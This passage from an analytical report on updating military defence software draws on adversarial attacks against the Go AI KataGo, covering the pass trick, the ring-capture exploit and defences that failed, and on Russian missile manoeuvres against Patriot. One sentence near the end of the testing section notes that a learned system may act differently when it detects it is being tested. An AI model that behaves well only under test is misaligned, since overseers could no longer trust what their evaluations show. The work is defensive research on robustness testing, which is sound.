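The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead), after training with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version, which would therefore have had a perfect score on a regression test based on the known attack.

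The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo made ten million steps, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, by the original estimate, or 10 per cent by a later one. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, so the estimate gave no useful warning.

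KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against an updated version making 32 search steps per move. But after more training, which used about half as much computing power as its earlier training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same version making 4,096 search steps per move.

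Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo, which had practised for longer on ring positions. They also put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. Finally, they trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. New attackers beat all of them:

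| Defended program | Attacker's training cost, compared with the program's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 steps | Attacker's wins at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The last compute figure is high because the new program had trained only briefly, while its attacker's total includes all the compute used to train the original ring attacker. The attacker's additional training took less compute than the program's own training.

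The nine-round version is the most relevant to updates. With enough search, it beat every earlier attacker in the series almost every time, so it would have passed a permanent regression set containing all the known attacks. A separately trained attacker, which used 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program, still won 81 per cent of games when the program made 512 search steps. The defence was more effective at 4,096 steps, where the attacker won only 4 per cent. In those nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

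Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, but one exploited a different weakness, inducing KataGo to give away two stones. Tseng and colleagues also cite *ResTNet* (2024), in which a program combining both kinds of network resisted ring positions better but remained vulnerable to some.

### What carries over to weapons

The Go results suggest that an update can repair the weakness developers know about and leave similar ones in place. If the navy adds drones flying at 38 metres per second to its scenario set and corrects the system, the enemy may try drones that weave at that speed, or that fly straight at 29 metres per second. Rerunning the old attacks can show that they no longer work, but not how long the enemy will need to find a new one.

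The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an enemy may lack. They could play as many games as they liked against a version that never changed, and they could see how it would respond to any position. In war, each practice attack uses up a drone, and the enemy may not know why the attack failed. When Wang and colleagues tried the ring attacker on two Go programs it had never trained against, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other. An enemy who practised on a rough imitation of the ship's system might do no better at first. But a 6 per cent success rate could be enough if drones are cheap. An enemy who captured a working system could also practise as freely as the Go attackers did.

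Go is also simpler than war in ways that should favour the defender. Both players see the whole board, and the rules allow only a limited number of moves. An enemy at sea can jam a radar, imitate a civilian aircraft or arrive with equipment nobody has seen before. But according to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could make the right decision in the critical positions almost every time. A watch officer might likewise see through a trick that fools the software, given enough time to look.

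### Russian missiles and Patriot in 2025

Russia's use of ballistic missiles against Ukraine in 2025 is a possible wartime example. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reported that in May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said Russian missiles were manoeuvring in flight, which made it harder for Patriot's software to predict where an interceptor could meet them. A missile that accelerates sideways at ten times gravity for two seconds ends up almost 200 metres from where it would otherwise have been. Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors can correct their course, but they have to collide with their target.

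The US Defense Intelligence Agency also said that the missiles' new manoeuvres had made it hard for Ukraine to use Patriot consistently. The *Special IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, cites this assessment and gives two examples. Ukraine shot down 1 of 7 ballistic missiles on 28 June, but shot down or suppressed 7 of 13 on 9 July.

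In October the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to follow a normal path and then dive steeply or swerve. *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports that Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August but only 6 per cent in September, although Russia launched fewer missiles in September. The percentages came from Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group (*Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses*, The Moscow Times, 2025).

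A longer series complicates this account. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a London defence institute, used a different dataset for Iskanders and similar North Korean missiles:

| Period in 2025 | Fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January until summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

Ihnat described the manoeuvres in May, but interceptions then rose before they fell again, so one change in flight path can't easily explain the whole pattern. The rates also depend on a few large successes. Six engagements produced 52 of the 67 summer interceptions, and in 36 of the 50 attacks Ukraine intercepted no missiles. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so some of the missiles that got through may have hit places that no battery protected.

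RUSI considers a steeper flight path a plausible cause. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile arriving twice as fast can turn with four times the force. But PAC-3 interceptors have hit much faster targets in tests, which counts against this explanation. Improved decoys are also plausible, though RUSI found no firm evidence for them. Ihnat gave further reasons in an interview with RBC-Ukraine: Russia was firing more missiles from several directions, and a single Patriot battery watches only one sector. RUSI doubts that large salvos are the main cause, because on some readings of the data Ukraine did better against larger groups.

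A shortage of interceptors could also have lowered the rate, and by 2026 it clearly mattered. Ukraine stopped none of the 23 Iskander-Ms that Russia fired overnight on 5–6 July 2026. *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, found that interception rates that year had broadly improved when new interceptors arrived. *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both the shortage and the missiles' steep, fast descent as reasons.

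The dispute matters to developers because each cause needs a different remedy. A new flight path requires better prediction, and new decoys require a better way to tell them from warheads. Software cannot fix a shortage of interceptors. Developers who blamed the flight path for the effects of a shortage might write an update that succeeded against every simulated attack but did not improve Kyiv's defence.

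Russia may also have relied on an ability it already had. RUSI quotes a 2019 article from a Russian engineering association that describes the Iskander as constantly changing its path, especially while accelerating and approaching its target. Developers could therefore have included such manoeuvres in their simulation scenarios years earlier, even if they couldn't know when Russia would use them more often.

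The response took months. In May, Ihnat thought that Ukraine's partners were already working on improvements. In November, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington said that the manufacturers were working with Ukraine to update Patriot, according to Roaten's *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*. By February 2026, Ukraine was giving Lockheed Martin data on Russian attacks so that the company could modify its PAC-3. A Ukrainian member of parliament called this a race of technologies, according to *Moskva pritvrdzuje, Kyjev inovuje* in the Slovak newspaper Pravda.

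### Countermeasures and drones

Results against long-range drones changed within weeks. In mass attacks selected by the Special Inspector General's report, 18 per cent of 472 drones evaded Ukrainian defences on the night of 31 May 2025, but only one of 447 did four weeks later. In July, 17 of 728 got through, or about 2 per cent. Yet CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* put the hit rate of Russia's Shahed attack drones that month at 15 to 20 per cent. It describes an adaptation race in which Russia coordinates its swarms better while Ukraine improves its short-range defences and electronic countermeasures.

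These figures don't show how long a version of drone software stays effective. The two sources count slightly different things, and routes, targets, weather and equipment changed along with the software. To measure a version's useful life, a force would have to record when it released each version, when results first declined, and what the enemy had changed by then. It could then plan its next update around the typical interval instead of the most recent success.

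Some countermeasures make an update irrelevant. During 2025 Russia expanded its use of front-line drones that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so jamming can't cut them off from their operators. A jammer wouldn't stop these drones even if it had passed every simulated test against radio-controlled ones and its developers could change its software overnight.

### Testing against opponents that learn

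Developers can use a learning program to play the enemy and look for the worst case before a real enemy finds it. For the ship, they would freeze the new version and let the program control the drones' speeds, paths and timing, within the limits of real drones. The program would earn a reward whenever a drone hit the ship or the ship fired at a friendly helicopter. Adaptive stress testing is designed to favour likely failures, but here the developers should not penalise the program for unusual enemy tactics, because a real enemy can choose them deliberately. They should still draw the weather and equipment faults at realistic rates.

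The same method can compare two versions. Developers could train one attacker against the old version and another against the new one, giving each the same computing time and the same number of simulated attacks. If, after training, the first succeeded in 40 per cent of its attacks and the second in 15 per cent, the update would have made the ship harder to exploit at that level of effort.

An unsuccessful attacker doesn't prove that the system is safe. During the nine rounds of Go training, the defended program seemed resistant after the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds. The final attacker beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. They started some later attackers from an early stage of training to encourage exploration, and one of these found that KataGo would give away stones. Developers should train several attackers from different starting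 points and assume the worst case is at least as bad as the most successful attacker's result. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training the defender with methods that use many varied opponents, but they did not test this.

A simulated attacker can use only the actions that the simulator contains, so it could never invent a fibre-optic drone. It may also win by exploiting a fault in the simulator, so someone has to check whether its successful attacks would be possible at sea.

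Human teams can fill some of these gaps, and US rules already call for testing against adaptive adversaries. A team with access to the ship's manuals and a workshop might think of using a cable, or of sending drones in behind a returning helicopter. But people also miss weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before the attacking programs did. Once the ring attack was known, a Go expert on the research team learned it from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo player online. It therefore makes sense for programs to search for weaknesses and for people to work out how an enemy might use them. This kind of testing may also miss behaviour that a supplier has hidden in a product, or that a learned system shows only in operation because it can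 tell when it is being tested.

### Randomised tactics

A system that always responds the same way is easier to exploit, so developers can have it choose at random among acceptable tactics. Suppose the ship can point its best sensor north or south. It stops 90 per cent of drones coming from the side the sensor faces and 50 per cent of those coming from the other side. In past attacks, 80 per cent of drones came from the north.

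| Tactic | Past mix of attacks | All from the north | All from the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch north | 82% | 90% | 50% |
| Choose at random each time | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the enemy learns that the ship always watches north, it will attack from the south and the ship will stop only half the drones. With the random tactic, the enemy gains nothing by switching sides. But in scenarios based on past attacks, the random tactic would lower the ship's success rate from 82 to 70 per cent, so the navy would probably reject it even though it does better against an enemy who adapts.

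When a system makes some of its choices at random, developers have to repeat each scenario many times to tell a new weakness from an unlucky choice. They should also confine the randomness to tactics such as where to point a sensor, because whether to fire at a friendly aircraft must never depend on chance.

### Faster updates and less time for checking

Armed forces can also respond by updating faster than the enemy adapts. If an update works for *L* days before the enemy counters it, and the next one takes *T* days to prepare, the force has an effective version for

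L / (L + T)

of the time. With *L* at 30 days and *T* at 20, that is 60 per cent. Suppose the 20 days consist of ten days' programming and ten days' testing. Cutting the tests to one day would raise the share to 73 per cent, so the pressure to do so would be strong.

The navy's 600 computers can complete 864,000 one-minute runs in a day, so the simulations could still be done in the shorter period. But there would be time for fewer live trials. At four a day, ten days allow 40 trials, and if the system passes them all, its failure rate is below about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One day allows four, and passing all four shows only that the rate is below 53 per cent. The officers who examine new failures and the lawyers who review new targets can't work ten times as fast either. Training a new simulated attacker may also take longer than a day, so the navy might test each version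 only against attackers trained on earlier ones. In Go, the defended versions beat attackers trained on earlier versions but lost to new ones.

Frequent releases create more opportunities for mistakes. If each update had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious regression, a navy that released one every 50 days would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one such regression in a year. With weekly updates, the chance would be 65 per cent.

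Frequent updates can make an enemy's practice out of date, but only if the versions differ enough. Wang and colleagues found that an attack developed against the latest version of the Go program KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but poorly against a much earlier one. An enemy who has learned to beat one version of a military system may therefore need little extra practice to beat the next.

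The navy can avoid part of this trade-off by preparing updates before it needs them. It could test versions with thresholds of 40, 30 and 20 metres per second, each with its own rules for helicopters and civilian aircraft, and keep the unused ones in reserve. When the drones slowed to 38, the ship could switch within minutes to a version already tested for the full ten days. This works only for countermeasures that the developers foresaw, and they would have to retest the reserve versions whenever the ship's other software changed.
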